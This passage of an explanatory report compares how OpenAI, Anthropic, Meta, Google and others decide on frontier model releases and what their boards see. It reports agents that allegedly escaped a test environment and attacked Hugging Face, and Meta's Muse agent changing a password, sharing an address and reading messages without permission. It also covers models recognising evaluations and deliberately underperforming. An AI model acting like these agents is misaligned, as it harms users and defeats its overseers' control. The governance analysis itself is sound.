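But version 2 doesn't require the committee's approval before a release. The chief executive's decision takes effect unless directors step in. This matters most when directors know too little. If every major release needed the committee's approval, directors who had not seen the evidence could delay a launch by refusing to approve it. With only a veto, they have to learn enough in time to object.

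### What did OpenAI add in 2026?

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 does not change this chain of decisions, and refers readers to version 2 for the details. Its main additions concern legal responsibility. One subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law. Another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, provides the models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice.

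The Irish company's directors oversee the severe risks in the framework "for EU purposes". OpenAI doesn't say what they receive before a launch or whether they can stop it. Directors normally have some control over what their company sells, so they might be able to keep a model out of Europe. They would have a much weaker claim to stop a release elsewhere.

Directors can also ask for the Safety and Security Model Report, which OpenAI writes for each model under the new framework to describe its assessment of the risks and its safeguards. If a model also falls under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to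 release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models frequently could use that exemption often, so directors should check that the new model's report addresses whatever had changed about the old one.

The SSC's part in writing the rules seems to have shrunk. In September 2024 OpenAI planned for the SSC to approve an integrated safety framework with criteria for successful launches. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides, as in the standard process. Under the 2026 framework, the legal department oversees updates and OpenAI presents material ones to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight".

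The 2024 plan may have meant a different document, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI took a power away from the committee. But a veto over releases is weaker if the people it restrains can change the test a release has to pass. OpenAI has to publish its reasons for a material change to the 2026 framework within 30 days after the update, so it could release a model under the new rule before publishing them.

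In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI said that during research it keeps a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and trains it with no live internet access. Once the model passes a safety review for internal deployment, employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, as the Chinese outlet IT Home reported. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring.

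OpenAI is vague about who checks the safety reviews between stages. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC, whereas version 2 makes SAG responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. "May" could be loose wording, or it could mean that other staff handle routine cases. If they do, directors might have no SAG recommendation to consult about a model's internal use.

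IT Home described a "Control Room" with which OpenAI can cut off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, so an order to stop could take effect quickly. Directors are likely to take far longer to find out that something needs to be stopped.

### How can directors learn what executives don't tell them?

Sometimes the executives don't know what has happened either. In November 2026, the California Attorney General sued the Foundation and the Group over the attack on Hugging Face that July. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped from the testing environment. No court has yet ruled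 on these allegations, but if staff missed the signs, even an honest briefing would have left them out.

One remedy is to appoint directors who know what to look for. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September that Paul Christiano was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and did foundational work on training models with human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and became a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

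Christiano can probably tell what is missing from a test report, which few company directors can do. The appointment limits what he can do for the government, where he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and argued that people who will challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger.

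One AI safety researcher criticised Christiano's decision in the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a forum copy of his explanation. The commenter, who like Christiano had been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that AI companies had "captured" much of AI safety research and that such ties had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with less integrity. The commenter took Christiano's decision as a commitment not to speak frankly about the company. That is a lot to infer from one appointment, but directors do owe the organisation confidentiality, so Christiano will learn more about OpenAI's safety problems but be less free to discuss them publicly.

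Directors can also learn about problems from employees. Under version 2, any employee can report a possible breach of the framework through the company's policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Version 2 doesn't require these reports to go to the SSC, so directors may depend on their regular contact with the safety teams to hear about them. Staff can also write to the committee directly, as three safety employees did in October 2026 after OpenAI had dismissed them. Former employees no longer risk their jobs by speaking up, but they have lost access to the latest evidence. If the committee wants early warnings, it therefore has to make it safe for current staff to raise concerns.

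OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), that four outside research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They are to work in a secure environment on the company's premises. The protocols for the assessments cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings.

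This may be the most useful of the new sources, because an assessor can look for problems that nobody at the company has noticed. Directors will also be able to read whatever the assessors publish, even if no executive mentions it. The committee would benefit even more from receiving the findings directly and before a launch.

### Has the committee used its powers?

Critics can point out that although OpenAI has said several times that the SSC can delay a release, its published accounts of the committee's work mostly describe reviews and briefings. In its November post, OpenAI presents the pauses in training and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's own choices, made when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Critics can also note that the SSC did not prevent the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, despite its authority over safety practices across OpenAI.

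OpenAI has answered the more general charge that its safeguards were inadequate. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that a spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. These are all steps that management took, and they don't show what the directors asked for, or when.

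In an interview in late 2025, Kolter said the committee could ask the company to delay a model until it had taken certain measures. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

The lack of a publicly known veto by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could mean that the committee reads what executives send and lets every launch go ahead. It could also mean that the committee raises objections privately and early enough for executives to fix the problem or postpone the launch without a formal order. In that case the committee would be doing its job well, but a count of vetoes wouldn't show it. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which is happening by stating in each system card whether the SSC reviewed the evidence before launch and whether it asked for changes. This would take two sentences and wouldn't reveal anything useful to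 an attacker.

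## Who decides at Anthropic, and what do its board and trustees receive?

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decides whether to release a frontier model together with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. The board of directors oversees them, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of the directors. Anthropic promises to send the board and the LTBT its main risk assessments without being asked, but since February 2026 both have normally received them after Amodei and the RSO have decided.

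Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and seems to be the latest version. Under this policy, the RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and settles how to interpret it. The RSO also proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive, so the same two people help write the policy and then apply it. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

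### The procedure before 2026

Under the first version of the policy, in 2023, the board approved the tests in advance. Anthropic ended this practice in October 2024, when version 2 took effect, because its most accurate tests changed too often. Staff instead had to use the best tests available at the time to argue that a model was far enough below each capability threshold.

Staff had to run a full assessment whenever "effective compute", a measure of how much training had gone into a model, had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a trained model. The results went into a Capability Report. If staff could not clear a model this way, the company had to apply stronger safeguards and argue in a second report that these were good enough. Version 2 also called for internal critics and outside experts to comment on the assessments.

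Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version of the older procedure, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model. Before going ahead, they had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the Capability Report and any feedback on it. The release did not require either body's approval, but directors and trustees were entitled to the evidence while they could still object.

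### What replaced it

Version 3.0 replaced the Capability Report with the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only inside the company if their risks from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) or automated research could significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any internal model doing large-scale research with full autonomy meets this condition.

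The schedule can leave a long gap between a model's release and the next report. If Anthropic published a report on 1 March covering its models as of 30 January, a model released on 31 January would not have to be in it, and the next report might not appear until 1 September. Anthropic partly fills this gap with separate analyses of single models. It must publish one when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from then to publish one.

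Those analyses must be public, but version 3.4 doesn't require the executives to send them to the board or the trustees before a release. They may well hear about a new model in a briefing, but they no longer have version 2's guarantee that they would receive the evidence for each deployment decision beforehand.

In exchange, they get a broader document. Each Risk Report must describe the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. It must also discuss whether its decisions to use certain models internally since the last report still seem reasonable. This review is especially useful to directors because it requires executives to assess their own record.

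Staff draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. Amodei and the RSO approve the report and decide on any plans that depend on it. They "promptly" send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the LTBT. The criticism lets directors see where the company's own experts found the argument weak, which they could not learn from a polished final draft.

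The executives can decide alone except when the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. In that case, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report. Version 3.4 doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major. If the executives do, they can avoid a vote by describing the comparison with rivals as a minor consideration. An overseer should therefore ask whether the decision would have been the same without that comparison.

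| Matter | Board of directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Receives it after approval | Receives it after approval |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Must approve | Must approve |
| Plans and developments related to Risk Reports | No regular briefing promised | Regular briefings |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | The company consults it on the choice of reviewers | Can request a review and must approve the reviewers |
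| Reports that staff have broken the policy | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of confirmed cases with a material safety risk | No notice promised |
| Changes to the policy | Must approve | The company consults it |

Two of the trustees' entries, on briefings and outside reviews, come from version 3.2, of April 2026. According to Anthropic's list of changes, that version let the trustees request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and it formally required regular briefings. Those briefings are to cover model training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses. The board has better access than the trustees to complaints from staff. If a complaint concerns the RSO, at least one of the people who can receive it must be a director.

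### Redactions and outside reviewers

Anthropic can remove material from the public version of a Risk Report for legal reasons, to protect its intellectual property or people's privacy, or to avoid helping someone cause harm. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason.

At least 200 employees must receive the full text. Before July 2026, the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and because some information was both important to the assessment and very sensitive. With 200 employees reading the full text, it would still be awkward for the company to publish a version that hides a serious problem, particularly as its non-disparagement agreements are not allowed to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

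An outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". The second condition is fairly easy to meet, because the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each declare that readers of the public version couldn't judge whether the conclusions are right.

The first condition is much harder to meet. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. For example, if computing power and better methods together normally improve training ninefold in a year, the speed has doubled when they improve it 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

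Since July, Anthropic has also made clear that a constant or slowing rate of progress does not meet this second test, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend does not show. A model could therefore do a great deal of the company's research without triggering a compulsory review. This makes the trust's right to request a review important, because it applies to any Risk Report.

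Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive the report, with almost no redactions, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The board and trustees could therefore have the report for more than five weeks before they see an independent opinion. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trustees consider a report, and may later require this.

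### One Risk Report, from threat to verdict

Anthropic's August 2026 report has a long section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, mainly concerning Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2". The section first describes how such a model could cause harm, then defines its terms and sets out eight numbered claims with the evidence for each. It then covers the limitations and the review that precedes internal use, and assesses the overall risk.

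Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm. It reaches a similar conclusion about undetected severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It also considers catastrophic harm from either kind of misalignment "likely to be mitigated".

The most worrying case is a model with severe, undetected misalignment across all contexts. Anthropic thinks such a model is very unlikely, but claims only that, if one existed, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The report's overall conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such model exists, and that claim most deserves a director's attention.

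Anthropic supports that claim in four ways. Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely. Deliberate attempts to design training that produces bad behaviour, and the particular training these models had, each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". The company also assessed the models' behaviour directly and found nothing that changed its view. Four moderately reassuring arguments can together make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. But if models behave well because they recognise tests, the direct assessment could be misleading, and so could the experience with earlier models, which went through similar tests. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

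The wording is also consistent with very different levels of risk. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such a model exists and the safeguards fail is 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 55%, the chance is 2.25%, more than five times as high. Anthropic says its Risk Reports quantify risk, so a director can fairly ask for the numbers behind each phrase.

A director can use the report to check whether every claim has evidence, whether the verdict accounts for the stated limitations, and what has changed since the previous report. The appendix on monitoring separates measures that can block a model's action from checks that can only detect it afterwards. That distinction matters if the harm would be irreversible. But a director cannot tell from any report whether the testers drew out a model's full ability, or what the monitors missed.

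The report also contains Claude's review of the assessment. The review may catch errors of logic, but it is weak evidence on the main question of whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

Outside reviewers can give directors more help. According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the research group METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low. Both points are useful to a director, because a sound conclusion reached by a doubtful method is reassuring about the current models, but the same method may fail on the next ones.

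### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began by restating the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 no longer contains that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

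Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required safeguards for future models too rigid. It now prefers to ask what a developer would have to argue, and which kinds of attacker or failure the argument would have to hold up against.

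Three commitments that depend on competitors replaced the old pledge:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
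- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover the hardest case, in which one competitor is close behind and is either careless or publishes too little for anyone to judge whether it is careful. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that all its competitors are safe, so neither promise applies.

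Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, and in version 3.1 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. That freedom is useful if the executives are cautious, but it doesn't give a director a commitment to hold them to.

Mowshowitz recounts an argument between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic who objected that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin listed this with other choices that seemed to him hard to reconcile with Anthropic's mission, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei countered with his own list, including aggressive filtering of biological content, the delay of the company's Mythos model, and support for export controls and California's frontier AI law.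 Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had given up a lot by doing these things, though he thought other considerations had forced the choice in several cases.

Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. They don't resolve Calvin's objection, because a commitment is meant to bind a company when it would rather keep the money. The financial pressure on Anthropic is also growing. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), in its filing to go public the company presents automating its own AI research as the core of its business plan, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

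Withdrawing a promise that the company expects to break still has some merit, since directors and governments might otherwise rely on it. Anthropic's argument also justifies some exception for when a rival is careless. But Anthropic could have kept the pledge as the normal rule and required its executives to prove that the exception applied. Under version 3, no promise to delay applies until somebody proves that the industry is in one of two favourable situations.

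The approval rule for reports that rely heavily on rivals' actions serves part of the purpose of the old pledge. In such a report, Anthropic must compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. The board and the trust then decide whether the argument is good enough, and the value of this check depends on whether they are able and willing to refuse.

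### How much power does the trust have?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form makes directors accountable only to shareholders, so the company designed a body of five trustees to choose some of the directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Their current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health.

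The board has seven seats. On 7 October 2026 the forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who filled them:

| Who elects the director | Directors |
|---|---|
| Holders of common shares | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacant seat |

The seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The vacancy mattered because, as loops pointed out, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a release and the other three had not, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie to let it go ahead. The trust was entitled to a majority on the board and could have gained one by filling the seat.

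Anthropic became a publicly traded company in November. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the share sale, the trust keeps its right to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company organised by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside investors therefore can't choose any director against the founders' wishes. This protects costly safety decisions from impatient shareholders, but it also leaves the trust as the only check on the founders.

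The trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to act through the directors it elects, and replace them if they refused. The Swiss magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but under the Responsible Scaling Policy it can do so directly only for Risk Reports that rely heavily on rivals. For any other release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace directors, which could easily take longer than a launch.

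Critics have long doubted that the trust could survive a serious conflict. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an AI Lab Watch blog post, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms that Anthropic had not published. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's but noted that a large enough majority of investors could end it. In October, loops read the company's certificate of incorporation and found no provision letting shareholders override the trust without the trust's consent. He concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

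Since the filing, the more serious limit on the trust seems to come from inside the company. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. That requirement is a safeguard, because many employees joined Anthropic out of concern about AI risk. But they also own shares and depend on the company's success. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that a staff revolt and investor pressure helped bring Sam Altman back four days after OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023. Trustees who expect to lose such a vote may decide not to challenge the founders.

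Another difficulty is that neither member of the board's safety and risk committee has a background in AI research like Zico Kolter's or Paul Christiano's. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names the members as Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and knows an industry in which regulators can refuse a product, and Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz likewise considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

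The trustees can make up for much of this by using the power they gained in April to ask for an outside review without the founders' permission. An outside reviewer could test the claim that no hidden misalignment exists far better than any trustee could.

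## How do other AI developers assign the decision?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all specify who decides on a release. At Meta, it is the Chief AI Officer or a director who works under him. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, requires approval from an "appropriate governance function" but doesn't say who that is. Neither Meta nor Google DeepMind gives its board a defined role in the decision.

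The table compares five companies' frameworks. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are both from April 2026. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (now SpaceXAI) published theirs in 2025 and may have changed their rules since.

| Developer | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Board's role | If a model crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards |
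|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers, with other experts as needed | An unnamed "governance function" | Not mentioned | No external release, but training can continue if the weights are secure enough |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Oversees "product and regulatory compliance" | No release at the high level; at critical, no further development either |
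| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend a decision | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | General oversight | Pause in development and release |
| Amazon | The testing team, then senior leaders | Senior leaders | None apparent | No release |
| xAI | Planned "owners" for each type of risk | Not named | None apparent | No release unless the model meets set test limits |

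### Who accepts the risk?

Google calls its capability thresholds for severe harm Critical Capability Levels, and in April it added lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels are meant to give staff warning before a model reaches one. Once a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case to support their estimate of the residual risk, and the governance function must find that risk acceptable before release.

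Google describes who does all this in a single paragraph, which says that responsibilities are clear "across all levels of the organization" and that its reviews have escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new governance section "thin". An outsider can't tell whether the governance function is one executive or a committee, whether its members also build the models, or whether a disagreement would reach the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google may have settled these questions internally, and a large company has some reason not to tie a policy to job titles that change, but after a bad release nobody outside would know whose judgement had failed.

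Meta names two officers to make the decision, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They first rate the model's risk without safeguards as critical, high, or moderate or lower. Other staff then review the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and one of the two officers orders more tests, asks for stronger safeguards or approves the release. Meta is inconsistent about whether the director can approve a release alone. One passage lets either officer decide, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

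Neither officer is independent of the people who build the models. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, who also leads the development of Meta's models, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*. Wang therefore helps rate the danger of models his own organisation builds and can then approve their release.

Meta also puts every launch through a company-wide risk review, and an internal governance team periodically examines how the company manages risk. However, under a reporting procedure that Meta is still developing, complaints that staff have broken the framework would go to the governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the director. Employees are most likely to complain about decisions made by the last two. Meta doesn't promise to tell its board about these complaints, whereas Anthropic's directors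 get quarterly updates on similar complaints at their company.

Microsoft's 2025 framework gave the decision to the executives who run its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They were to receive a recommendation and the test results from before and after safeguards were applied. At Amazon, senior leaders had to approve the safeguards for any model that had crossed a threshold, and then decide whether to release it. xAI planned to make particular people responsible for particular risks, but didn't say who would approve a release.

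Directors of any company have the kind of general oversight that Meta and Microsoft describe. None of the five companies appears to have promised to give its directors the test results before a release.

### What happens when safeguards fall short?

All five companies say they would hold back a model in some circumstances, but they differ on whether they would also stop building it. For misuse risks, Google requires deployment safeguards only before an external release. Until then, it can keep training the model and let staff use it, as long as it judges the weights secure enough. If a model has substantially sped up AI research, Google also requires safeguards before high-risk internal uses, such as automating that research, but not before further development.

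This makes sense for misuse, since criminals can't misuse a model without access to it. It is less reassuring if the model itself misbehaves, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

Meta's earlier framework promised to stop development at the critical level, as Tom's Guide reported in *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. Version 2 replaces this with "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because Meta still says it will continue only once it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. More worryingly, Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attaches no such condition to models at the high level, though theft of a critical model would be worse.

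Meta is more exact than Google about some of its evidence. To test hacking ability, Meta starts with simple challenges, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If the rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high and won't deploy it as planned until testers have tried it on harder tasks, such as moving through a defended company network. The rule is well designed because a team that runs out of time for the harder tests has to delay the launch.

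Meta gives an example of what it would accept on biological weapons from a model above the moderate level. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get round its refusals. It could give unsafe answers to 60% of those tricks and still pass. That looks lenient, although Meta may set a stricter limit for more dangerous models, and an unsafe answer on a test is far from a working weapon. A director can ask Meta why 40% is enough, but would find it much harder to question Google's standard, which is only that the risk must be "acceptable".

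Google also takes marginal risk into account. When it judges the residual risk of misuse, it can consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker protections. Its framework has no counterpart to OpenAI's public acknowledgement or Anthropic's board vote, so a rival's release could change Google's decision without directors or the public hearing about it.

### How did the frameworks score?

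In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

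Of the twelve developers, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the researchers were asking for much that no developer had yet promised. They took their benchmark from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which came partly from the same group. Reasonable disagreement with some of the criteria wouldn't explain why most companies scored so far below what their competitors had managed.

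The gap was widest in governance, which includes decision-making, internal challenge, audit and board oversight. A company that copied the best practices there would have scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. For risk analysis, the scores were 39% and 17%. The study suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. A company can name the person who decides, and say what it will send its directors, without a scientific breakthrough.

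The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The researchers found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto at most companies. Phrases like "may consider" let executives choose whether to take major steps such as pausing development.

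These scores don't measure how a company behaves. A company may have a strict committee that it has never described in public, or a risk officer whom everyone ignores. The researchers acknowledge this, and they also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A high score is therefore better evidence that outsiders could catch a company breaking its commitments than that its models are safe.

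Several of the scores are also out of date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, another comparison of twelve developers, lists version 3.0 of Google's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, and both companies have since replaced those versions. OpenAI has added a second framework. Meta replaced its framework in April and described the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

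Meta would probably score higher now that it has a Director of Alignment and Risk, although the director reports to the person who runs model development. Google might score slightly higher for its paragraph on governance. A reader still couldn't tell from either score whether anyone in the company can refuse a launch that the chief executive wants.

### Who decided on Muse and Argon?

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can operate apps on a user's behalf. Muse is a different product from Muse Spark, the AI model that Meta unveiled in April. A week after the launch, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had held Muse back by several months for safety and security work, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He presented the delay as part of the company's daily work, according to Infobae's *Zuckerberg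 cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026), and didn't say who had ordered it.

There is more evidence about who ended the delay. The Indian Express reported that in August Zuckerberg met Wang and Nat Friedman, the head of AI products, to discuss a popular agent from a small startup called Instinct. Three unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting said he declared Muse ready for release despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew of safety problems in recent tests, including one in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta released it on 8 September. A spokesperson disputed that pressure from Instinct prompted the release, and cited the earlier delay as evidence of Meta's care.

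Both accounts could be true, because Meta could have delayed Muse for good reasons and then released it, with some known faults, once a competitor appeared. A Meta vice president said the company had a version it could have released by about April and spent the following months on safety features. After launch, Muse gave a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without permission, and in another case read someone's private messages.

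If the sources are right, Zuckerberg made a decision that Meta's framework assigns to Wang or the director. That wouldn't necessarily violate the framework, which covers catastrophic risks, because a changed password is far from catastrophic. But it suggests that naming a decision-maker offers limited protection when the chief executive has already decided. Meta's directors would also struggle to overrule Zuckerberg, who chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes.

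The directors saw Friedman demonstrate Muse in February, seven months before the launch. A demonstration mostly shows what a product can do when it works. In tests with employees, the agent sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. The Indian Express doesn't report whether anyone told the directors about those tests or asked for their view before the release.

Even less is public about who decided on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most powerful model. According to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google withheld it from the general public on 30 September 2026 and gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, so that hackers couldn't misuse it. Google also gave the American government early access. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely required "a phased approach". Arab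 News doesn't say whether he made the decision or only announced it, and Google's framework doesn't identify the governance function.

The restriction fits Google's rules. The company considers the scope of a release when it judges the residual risk, so a model that is too dangerous to release to everyone may be acceptable for a few hundred vetted experts. For a small release to trusted testers, Google can skip its full assessment of critical capabilities if the governance function accepts the risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) does include such an assessment, along with outside tests and a section on whether the model deliberately underperforms when tested.

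Kanchwala reports in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google plans to give access next to paying API customers (developers who build on the model) and AI Ultra subscribers, but hasn't confirmed a date for a general launch. Google knows less about each new group of users, so the argument that justified the first release won't be enough to justify the next. Alphabet's directors would need to hear about each decision to expand access before it took effect, and Google doesn't promise this in its framework.

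## What does the law require boards to oversee?

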